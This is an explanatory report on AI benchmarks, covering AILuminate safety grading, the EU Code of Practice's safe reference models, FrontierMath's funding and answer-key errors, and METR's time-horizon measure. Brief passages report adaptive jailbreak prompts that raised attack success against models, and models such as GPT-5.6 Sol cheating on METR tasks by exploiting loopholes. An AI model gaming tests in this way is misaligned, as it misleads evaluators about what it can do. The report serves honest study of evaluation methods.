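Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that a system's margin of error can span more than one grade and that it widens for less safe systems. Chance also has more effect on the grades for single categories, which rest on only 1,000 prompts. If the reference gives 10 violating responses in a category, a different draw of prompts would typically change that count by about 3, yet going from 14 violations to 15 lowers a system's grade from Good to Fair.

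The human labels may also contain mistakes. MLCommons commissioned a Stanford University psychiatry laboratory to examine responses about suicide and self-harm, because experts may recognise harmful answers that ordinary annotators miss. Judges trained on the ordinary annotators' labels could learn the same mistakes, and comparing their verdicts with those labels would not reveal them.

### Results and later versions

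The first results covered systems from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and from sponsors that wanted to take part. MLCommons also included OLMo, an older open model with less safety training, to show how difficult the test was.

A version in French followed. Its results page, MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, lists grades for only three systems. Mistral Large, tested with a filter on its output, earned a Very Good. Gemma 2 9B and Phi 3.5 Mini, small open models of the kind that can serve as the reference, earned a Good. Another three systems, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA (which employs the first author of the AILuminate paper), met the criteria for inclusion, but their providers either prohibited testing or asked MLCommons to leave out the results. As with AITE, the published grades may therefore give too favourable a picture of the field. MLCommons also warns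 that a good grade means only that the test found no critical weakness, not that the system is safe.

The lack of expert attackers in version 1.0 is a serious gap. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval repeatedly adjusted its prompts based on a model's responses, and the prompts' success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Techniques that worked well on one model often worked less well on another, so a fixed list of prompts may miss the ones that would work against a particular system.

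MLCommons has since published a draft test of such attacks, AILuminate Jailbreak v0.5, which uses text alone or text with images. It keeps the same hazard categories and judging method but measures how much a system's safety declines under attack, using the system's ordinary result as the baseline. The draft covers mainly open-weight models and does not name them in its results. MLCommons is also working on a Hindi version of AILuminate, and its website lists the Chinese version both as available and as still in development.

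### Safe reference models in the EU's Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) uses earlier models to decide how much checking a new one needs. The Code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting wrote that they had expected the obligations to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. Fully checking all of them would take a lot of work, much of it on models less capable than those already in use.

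A developer can reduce that work by comparing a new model with a "safe reference model". It compares them separately for each risk, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or a loss of human control over the model. The developer must know the reference model well, including its design, capabilities, tendencies and safety measures. The Code assumes that a developer knows its own models this well, as well as any others for which the developer has all the information needed for a full risk assessment, including the parameters. There must also be no reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

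The reference model must also have either passed the Code's full risk assessment or been on the market before the Commission published the chapter in July 2025. If it passed the assessment, the EU's AI Office must have received the developer's report on it. The drafters' statement names OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market at the time. Such models can qualify without an assessment under the Code if they meet the other conditions.

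The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if the developer:

- foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question;
- finds that its scores on relevant, state-of-the-art "light-weight benchmarks" are all equal to or lower than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error"; and
- knows of no difference between the models, and has no other reason to believe, that would suggest a material increase in risk.

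The developer may ignore a small increase in capability if it does not materially increase the risk, but must leave a safety margin for measurement errors and missing information.

If the new model meets these conditions, the developer doesn't have to hire independent evaluators to test it for that risk before release, or give outside researchers free access to it afterwards. The developer also doesn't have to publish a summary of its safety report. If the model is similarly safe for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the six-monthly update of the report, although serious incidents and other major changes can still require one. The developer must still assess the risks, run its own evaluations, and send the AI Office a report that justifies the comparison.

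The Code also uses a simpler comparison for security. It does not require a developer to protect a model against theft if the model is less capable than at least one that anyone can download, because thieves would gain little from stealing it.

### How errors can pass from model to model

AILuminate's reference gets stricter as small models improve, whereas the Code lets developers keep using a model from 2025 or earlier as their reference. Developers will also usually compare a new model with one of their own, because they rarely know enough about a competitor's. Two companies could therefore both claim that their new models are similarly safe to their reference models while using very different standards.

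A comparison with an earlier model can also repeat a mistake in the assessment of that model. Suppose a developer's tests missed model A's ability to help with a cyberattack. Model B has the same ability and similar scores, so the developer classifies it as similarly safe and then uses it as the reference for model C. The Code does not prohibit this chain, as long as B has been through the required assessment. Independent evaluators might have found the problem in B or C, but the developer is allowed to skip their evaluation. If A was on the market before July 2025, independent evaluators may never have tested any of the three models for this risk.

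Small increases can also add up. If A scores 60% on a test of hacking skills, the developer might reasonably disregard a score of 61% for B. But if each new model scores one point higher than the last, the tenth successor will score 70%, even though no single comparison showed a meaningful change. The developer's own evaluations might reveal the trend, but comparing every successor with A, or with the last model that outsiders tested, would be more reliable.

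Saturated benchmarks cause a related problem. If A and B both score 99% on an easy test, their scores meet the Code's condition even if B is far more capable on harder tasks. The requirement to use state-of-the-art benchmarks should prevent this if developers replace their tests quickly enough. On tests that are not saturated, a new flagship model will usually beat its predecessor and so fail to qualify. The exemption is therefore likely to be most useful for smaller and cheaper models.

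If someone discovers a mistake and A loses its status as a safe reference model, the Code gives the developer six months to find another suitable reference for B or complete the checks it skipped. B can stay on the market during that time unless other rules require the developer to withdraw it. The Code doesn't specify what happens to C, although a serious problem in A would probably also be a good reason to doubt B as a reference.

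It is unclear whether any developer has relied on the provision. Outsiders may not notice when a developer uses a safe reference model, because the justification goes to the AI Office and the developer no longer has to publish a summary of the report. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, included a section on similarly safe models in a sample safety framework that companies can adapt. The Code's signatories discussed a different kind of comparison at their July 2026 meeting, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). Some companies' safety frameworks have "marginal-risk" clauses that let them consider advancing a model's capabilities because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe model. The AI Office emphasised that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with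 appropriate safeguards.

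## Mathematics problems commissioned by a developer: FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred mathematics problems that Epoch AI, which also publishes the Capabilities Index, uses to test AI models. OpenAI commissioned the first 300 problems and owns them. Each problem has a definite answer, so a computer can score a model without the judges that AILuminate uses. But the scores are reliable only if the problems and answer key are correct, and in 2026 Epoch found errors in 42% of the problems.

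### How Epoch built the test

Epoch announced the test in November 2024. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that none of six leading models had solved more than 2% of the problems, although the best models scored above 90% on older mathematics tests. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed to the test, including professors, question writers for the International Mathematical Olympiad, and winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. A typical problem takes a specialist hours or days to solve.

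Epoch hired some authors as contractors. Its job advertisement, *Question Writer, Math Benchmark (Contractor)*, lists pay of $2,000 a month for full-time authors plus $300 to $1,000 per question, depending on difficulty. Epoch expected a full-time author to earn about $10,000 a month and write 30 to 100 questions in total. At those rates, the fees for 300 questions would total $90,000 to $300,000, excluding the monthly payments and staff costs. Epoch originally planned for around 1,000 questions, according to Epoch AI's *Open positions*.

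To keep the questions out of training data, Epoch barred authors from putting them on services such as Slack, Discord or Google Drive. According to the Financial Times' *Can ChatGPT win a Fields Medal?*, it collected the questions through the encrypted messaging app Signal.

The answer to each problem is an exact object, such as a whole number, a matrix or a formula. The model can run Python code while it works, and it submits a short program that must produce the answer within 30 seconds. A script then compares the result with the stored solution. Problem writers chose large numbers or complicated objects as answers so that a model would have less than a 1% chance of guessing correctly without doing the mathematics.

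The script does not check the model's reasoning, so a model could compute a few small cases, spot a pattern and extrapolate. Reviewers looked for such shortcuts, but one contributor, commenting on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, wrote that the problems vary greatly in how easy they are to guess. Models can also find legitimate shortcuts that the problem's author overlooked. A preliminary analysis in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* suggests that GPT-5.4 Pro solved one problem by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work.

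Other mathematicians reviewed each problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty. Epoch then commissioned second reviews of a random sample and found that about 1 in 20 problems needed correction. It sorted the first 300 problems into three tiers, from undergraduate to advanced graduate level.

Epoch AI added Tier 4, which has research-level problems, in July 2025. Epoch completed the tier at a two-day meeting of several dozen mathematicians. It asked participants to bring a problem based on a technique from their own research and to work with colleagues to make it resistant to the strategies of current AI models. Judges chose the best problem partly by how long they expected it to resist AI models.

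Epoch also held a contest to obtain a human baseline. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition* describes a 4.5-hour session with $150 for each participant and $10,000 in prizes. A session that short can't provide a baseline for research problems that take a specialist several days.

### OpenAI's ownership and access

Epoch first named OpenAI as the funder in December 2024, shortly before OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored about 25%. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement publicly, and had asked for it before the November announcement. The agreement did allow Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Epoch concedes in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that many contributors did not know this and that it should have informed them more systematically. Epoch also confirms there that OpenAI owns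 the 300 problems and that the investor Nat Friedman paid for an earlier pilot.

Epoch can test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch planned to withhold the solutions to 50 of the 300 problems from OpenAI. The table shows what OpenAI could see by the time Epoch tested GPT-5.4 in early 2026. The table leaves out 12 problems Epoch had published as samples.

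| | Private problems | Problems OpenAI could see | Solutions OpenAI could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 |

Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch, said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the material. Nat McAleese of OpenAI said the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. McAleese's assurance is broader, because a developer can benefit from a test without training on it, for example by choosing the training method that produces the highest score. But it covers only two models, and outsiders cannot verify either assurance.

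### The case for and against developer funding

Epoch argues that high-quality tests on this scale need substantial resources. Few people can write research-level problems, and even fewer can check them. Epoch says it approached several potential funders before choosing OpenAI, which also contributed technical expertise. Other developers benefited too, because Epoch tested their models on problems they had not paid for. There is some evidence that Epoch publishes results its funders would not welcome. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists a score of 2% for xAI's Grok 4, although xAI paid Epoch to run that evaluation.

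The argument against this arrangement is that only OpenAI could study the problems. It could see exactly where its models failed and commission similar problems for practice, while Google and Anthropic could not. It could also run the test privately as often as it liked. Epoch was not involved in OpenAI's evaluation of o3 and got different results when it tested the model itself. Epoch said possible reasons include OpenAI's use of a better harness, more computing time, and a different selection of problems (an earlier set of 180).

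Epoch replies that it can test OpenAI's models on problems whose solutions OpenAI has never had. Its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* that he believed OpenAI's report, but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run this test. Epoch was still preparing the held-out problems at the time.

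The later results do not show a clear advantage. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of those whose solutions it lacked. Epoch says the difference is not statistically significant, but the 95% interval of roughly −5 to +25 points does not rule out a substantial advantage. The comparison also tests only the effect of having the solutions, because OpenAI had the text of all 290 problems and could have worked out the missing solutions itself.

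Tier 4 is a better check on whether access helped, because Epoch withheld 20 of its problems from OpenAI. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of these, but only 25% of the 28 that OpenAI could see. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a similar gap for GPT-5.2 Pro, at 50% and 18%. If access had helped much, both models should have scored higher on the problems OpenAI could see, unless the held-out problems were easier. Epoch could test for that by checking whether a Google or Anthropic model shows a similar gap between the same two groups of problems.

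Companies without access have also set records. A Google system had the highest Tier 4 score in May 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the corrected version in June. Access therefore did not guarantee OpenAI first place, but it may still have raised OpenAI's scores.

### Tier 4's scores and its errors

In its description of Tier 4, Epoch predicts that some problems might remain "unsolved by AI for decades". On launch day the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 6.25%, according to Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*. The table shows the scores since then. Tier 4 had 50 problems until June 2026 and 43 afterwards, and the scores exclude the two problems that Epoch published as samples.

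| Date | System | Problems solved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 3 of 48 | 6% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 6 of 48 | 13% |
| By January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 15 of 48 | 31% |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 18 of 48 | 38% |
| May 2026 | AI co-mathematician | 23 of 48 | 48% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 40 of 41 (corrected version) | 97.6% |

Epoch did not test every model under the same conditions. In November 2025, it let models process ten times as much text, because they were increasingly reaching the limit. It tested GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website after technical problems with its usual harness. Google's *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a system that used its own tools, with no limit on the number of model calls or the text generated. Epoch typed the problems into this system and collected the answers itself, so Google's developers never saw them.

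Chance also affects the result of a single run. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that it solved eight different problems in total.

In May 2026 Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* explained that Epoch believed most of the flags were valid, and Epoch said it would release a corrected version after a thorough human review. That version came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43.

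In January, Epoch had already fixed errors that could deny models credit for good work on three problems. The scoring software had mishandled answers to one Tier 4 problem, and five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 gained a point when Epoch regraded them. Another Tier 4 problem had a faulty statement, and Epoch gave the corrected text to every model that had scored above 10%. On the third problem, a public sample, several models had answered 281,718,171,540, which was correct for the problem as written but not as its author had intended it.

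The error rate was about eight times the 1 in 20 that Epoch had estimated in 2024. One likely reason is that checking such a problem independently can take as long as solving it, so reviewers may have followed the author's solution instead of working out their own. The search for problems that AI models can't solve probably raised the error rate further, because a problem with a wrong stored answer looks extremely hard when every model that solves it correctly is marked wrong.

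This is a general difficulty with tests far beyond current models. While models score 2%, nobody learns much from their wrong answers. Once they can solve most of the problems, reviewers have reason to check the answer key when several strong models disagree with it. But reviewers might accept a mistake that the models share, which is why Epoch needed people to confirm the flags.

The errors also lowered the old scores. If all 19 faulty Tier 4 problems were among the 48 private ones and Google's system solved none of them, its 23 correct answers came from 29 sound problems, a score of 79% rather than 48%. The true figure may be lower, because an error does not always prevent a model from matching the stored answer.

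The faulty problems may also have misled Epoch about the limits of the models. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* examined more than 100 runs by different models, which together had solved 57% of the problems at least once. The review later found errors in 128 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, so only 57% had been sound. The figures match partly by coincidence, since the solved problems need not be the sound ones, but errors in the problems may explain much of what had looked like the limit of the models' ability.

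Models scored higher on the corrected version, but their ranking stayed broadly similar, according to Epoch's posts collected in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. This makes sense because every model had faced the same faulty problems. A claim that one model was better than another was therefore more reliable than a claim that a model could solve 40% of research-level problems.

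The rise from 48% in May to 97.6% in September reflects both better models and corrections to the test. The two versions contain different problems and answers, so the difference between the scores does not measure progress. Epoch has tested some older models on the corrected version, and those results are the right comparison for newer models.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds its newest model's score to 98% and describes that score as the limit of what the test can measure. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in September 2026 that Epoch had declared Tier 4 saturated after Astra solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The tier had lasted about 14 months.

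### Tests built from unsolved problems

Epoch had started work on a replacement before Tier 4 was saturated. In January 2026 it released a pilot of FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of problems that no mathematician had solved. Such a test has no answer key, so Epoch chose problems whose solutions are easy to check. One problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. A computer can check a proposed grid almost instantly, but nobody had found one that worked. In August 2026 Epoch provisionally credited AI with solving the problem, after an Anthropic researcher reported a solution by three people and Claude.

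Epoch is the sole owner of this set, which received support from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. Epoch sells access to the checking programs to any company, whereas it had made an exclusive arrangement for the earlier tiers. So far only OpenAI has bought access.

The checking programs take a lot of work to write and can be wrong. Epoch removed two problems in July 2026 because their programs would not have recognised correct solutions reliably enough. It estimates that 10–40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind, so even a perfect mathematician might score only 60%. Choosing problems that matter is also difficult. Epoch later dropped the first problem that AI solved, a question about hypergraphs, because it was not notable enough.

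Most open problems don't fit this format, because they ask for a proof of a general statement rather than an object that a computer can check. In September 2026 Epoch released FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester, who catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them from the 652 that were still open. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that a human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. They describe the choice as personal and subjective, and seven of the problems concern one of Bloom's favourite topics, Sidon sets (sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum).

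A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. Lean's core program, the kernel, checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Another program, Comparator, confirms that the model has proved exactly the required statement without adding assumptions. Comparator runs separately from the model's workspace, so the model cannot tamper with the result. Because these programs check the proofs, the test does not need expert referees like those who grade written proofs in First Proof, a test with a similar aim.

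A conjecture can still be mistranslated into Lean. If the Lean version is accidentally easier than the original, a valid proof solves the wrong problem. Volunteers and Google DeepMind had already translated 50 of the conjectures for a public library. Epoch used AI to translate the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) acknowledges that Epoch's staff are not Lean experts and says that Epoch is looking for more reviewers.

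### Results on the Erdős problems

Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access, but it can search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. Epoch tested five models this way. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures (3%). GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

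Epoch gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different settings. These do not count towards its score, and the number of attempts varied by problem. The last two columns of the table combine these attempts with the official run.

| Problem | Official run | Successes in all attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over budget | Disproved in 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved for $218 | Disproved in 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
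| 126 | Proved for $247 | Proved in 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Unsolved | Proved in 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Unsolved | Proved in 1 of 3 | $617 |
| The other 63 | Unsolved | None | None |

The official run cost roughly $20,000 for two solutions, or about $10,000 each. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000 for five solutions, or over $44,000 each. Reporting five solutions as Astra's result would multiply its score by two and a half without showing that spending rose elevenfold. It would also make comparisons with the other four models unfair, because their scores come from a single attempt per problem.

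Problem 1 is not in the official count because of a pricing mistake. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch calculated Astra's spending at the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. Attempts that should have stopped at $300 cost up to $572. Epoch recalculated every cost and excluded the solution to Problem 1, which had cost $405. The correction is imperfect because the model had paced its work according to an incorrect budget display.

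The excluded result is still important. The problem concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. In a set of the first *n* powers of two, the largest member is 2ⁿ⁻¹, or half of 2ⁿ. Mathematicians had found sets whose largest member was only about 22% of 2ⁿ. Erdős asked in 1931 whether the largest member must always be at least some fixed percentage of 2ⁿ, a question he called "perhaps my first serious problem". Astra proved that no such percentage exists.

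A score on this test may understate a model's mathematical ability, because the model must also write its proof in Lean. Another OpenAI model had settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture with an 18-page proof, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that Lean's library did not yet contain. A model with a correct idea could easily spend $300 before finishing that kind of Lean proof.

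The test also shrinks as people and AI systems solve the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. Models trained after a solution appears may have memorised it. Epoch's remedy is to drop problems solved before a new model's training data ends and compare all models on the rest. For a model trained after October, that would leave at most 51 problems. Astra would score zero on them, because both problems it solved in the official run would be dropped.

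## Tasks timed on human experts: METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit evaluator in Berkeley, California, pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, records how long they take, and tests AI models on the same tasks. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human time, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

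Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They wanted a scale that would stay useful longer than ordinary tests, whose designers often pick problems because current models fail them. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, includes only questions that passed a screening against the best models of the time. Choosing problems this way biases the comparison with people, and models of very different ability can all score near zero or near the maximum. The time a task takes people has no upper limit, so METR can in principle extend the scale by adding longer tasks.

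### The tasks and the people who did them

The first version had 170 tasks from three collections. The shortest 66, called software atomic actions, are single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files. Another 97 come mainly from HCAST, a collection of software tasks lasting from 1 minute to 30 hours. One 9-minute task is to fix a faulty input file for a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a script that does it. The last 7, from RE-Bench, are machine learning research problems that METR rates at eight hours each. A program scores every task.

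METR times professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, whom it calls "baseliners". They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agent, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible.

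METR then calculates each task's length as the geometric mean of its successful completion times. If two people finish in 4 and 9 hours, the task's length is √(4 × 9) = 6 hours, compared with an ordinary average of 6.5. The geometric mean gives less weight to one very slow attempt. It also suits a scale on which the step from 1 hour to 2 counts as much as the step from 10 hours to 20.

Kwa and colleagues obtained human times for 148 tasks from more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. METR's researchers estimated the times for another 21 tasks. The RE-Bench problems have no natural finishing point, so a model succeeds on one if it matches the average score of people who worked on it for seven to nine hours.

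### From human times to a time horizon

For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time *t*:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), *h* is the model's time horizon, and β determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The formula resembles the mixed model that NIST applied to public tests, but NIST estimated difficulty from the models' answers, whereas METR uses the time humans take.

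Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 2 hours and a β of 0.6. An 8-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the expression in brackets is 0.6 × (1 − 3) = −1.2, and the chance of success is about 23%. METR finds the 80% horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, by setting the expression to 1.39, since σ(1.39) is 0.8. That length is 1.39 / 0.6 = 2.3 doublings below the 50% horizon, or about 24 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than their 50% horizons.

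The curve describes averages over many tasks. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes at the time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knows only that a task takes people two hours therefore can't tell whether GPT-5 handles it reliably.

For each new model, METR's staff first try out harnesses on a small development set. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger test set, about 1,000 runs in all, and check the records for cheating. METR says this takes at least one to two weeks, partly because the software or the tasks often need repairs.

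The first time horizons ranged from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. The horizon of the best models had doubled about every 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240. Kwa and colleagues trusted this rate more than any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise every model's horizon together. They calculated that models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031 if the trend continued.

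### Funding and costs

According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, METR gets most of its money from private philanthropies, including the Audacious Project. AI companies give it free computing credits, but no money, in exchange for help with testing their models. Unlike FrontierMath, which is mostly owned by OpenAI, METR's tasks don't belong to any developer. METR still needs developers' cooperation to test models before release, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with them.

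One of the paper's authors put the cost of baselining the first suite at more than $150,000, or about $60 an hour if that covers the 2,529 hours in the paper. METR reused the results for every model it tested. By the end of 2025 it had horizons for 33 models, so the human baselines had cost roughly $4,500 per model.

Timing people quickly gets more expensive as tasks get longer. At $50 an hour, one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. In the first suite, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. At that rate, and if failed attempts last as long as successful ones, each successful attempt would cost about $16,000. Two successful attempts at each of 30 such tasks would cost over $900,000, six times the cost of the entire first suite.

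### Version 1.1 and its effect on earlier results

In January 2026 METR released version 1.1 of the suite. It added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 tasks and changed 53, leaving 228. Most of the changed or removed tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring, or loopholes that a model could exploit. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but only 5 of the 31 had measured human times, one fewer than before. METR's staff or other experts had estimated the times for the rest.

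METR then tested 14 models again. The table gives some of the results in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | First version | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
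| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

Most of the new estimates fall within the old intervals, although the one for the later GPT-4 lies just outside. But the estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, which widened the gap between them. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times that of the later GPT-4 on the first version and 59 times on version 1.1. The later GPT-4 had also seemed clearly better than the earlier one on the first version, but this difference almost disappeared on version 1.1.

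The estimated rate of progress changed too, with the doubling time for models released since 2023 falling from 165 days to 131. Over two years, that raises the implied increase from 21-fold to 48-fold. METR thinks the new tasks likely come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and acknowledges that it had no rigid criteria for selecting them. An hour on version 1.1 is therefore not quite equivalent to an hour on the first version, even though both refer to human time.

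METR had also switched its harness from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. To separate the effect of the harness from that of the new tasks, it ran five models on the old tasks with both harnesses. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria. On the new tasks, however, each of the three models METR compared had nearly the same horizon with either harness. METR concluded that the harness explained only a small part of the changes.

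METR left 19 of the first version's 33 models out of the comparison, in some cases because their developers had withdrawn them. Running GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 again would have required major changes to the harness, so the long-run trend combines their old results with new results for later models. An evaluator that recalibrates a scale can therefore expect to lose some reference points.

### The top of the scale

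METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to find the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and by early 2026 it had too few. METR acknowledged in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that the tasks behind the original measure had mostly taken contractors eight hours or less. Lee (2026) reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in early April was about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. He pointed out that the apparent acceleration since late 2025 might be a statistical artefact.

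The formula shows why the intervals are so wide. With a β of 0.6, a model with a 16-hour horizon would solve about 65% of 8-hour tasks and 37% of 30-hour tasks, while a model with a 32-hour horizon would solve about 77% and 51%. With only 31 long tasks, the measured success rate on them has a standard error of up to 9 percentage points, so METR could easily mistake one of these models for the other.

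When so few tasks determine the result, the details of the calculation also matter more. On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and the 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 includes it. On 8 May METR added an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It has since warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

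In June METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the result depended on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. Suppose that on 16-hour tasks a model succeeds without cheating in 40% of runs, cheats in 20% and fails in the rest. If METR counts cheating as failure, the success rate is 40%. If it counts cheating as success, the rate is 60%, and if it discards those runs, the rate is 50%. With a β of 0.6, these rates correspond to horizons of about 10, 26 and 16 hours.

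Counting cheating runs as failures makes sense for someone who wants to know how useful a model is, because a model that cheats has not done the work. But it may understate what the model can do, since the model might have succeeded honestly without the loophole, and an underestimate matters more to someone assessing danger. METR did not consider its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust.

### The November 2026 update

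On 20 November METR replaced the suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced the TH2 tasks and estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, the new tasks should take people far longer than the original ones, and some are more open-ended.

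Early in the year, a METR researcher doubted in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that colleagues could create similar software tasks that would still measure the best agents by December. Agents had already written a web browser and a C compiler, both imperfect, and each would have taken people weeks or months.

METR determined the difficulty of the TH2 tasks partly by estimating it and partly by timing people. Estimates are hard to avoid for long tasks, because a 160-hour task takes a person four working weeks and costs at least $8,000 per attempt. But errors in the estimates can distort the time horizon's growth rate as well as its level. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon grows tenfold in a year. Suppose METR's times were right for the tasks that place last year's models on the scale, but twice as long as they should be for the tasks that place this year's. The true growth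 would then be fivefold, and the doubling time 5.1 months. If the times for this year's models were instead half as long as they should be, the true doubling time would be 2.8 months.

In 2025 Kwa and colleagues could argue that errors in the tasks largely cancelled out, because they shifted all the models' time horizons in the same direction. That argument is weaker when the models are so far apart that different tasks determine their horizons. A few well-chosen human baselines on the longest tasks, even at $8,000 each, would therefore improve the estimate of the trend more than many more baselines on the short ones.

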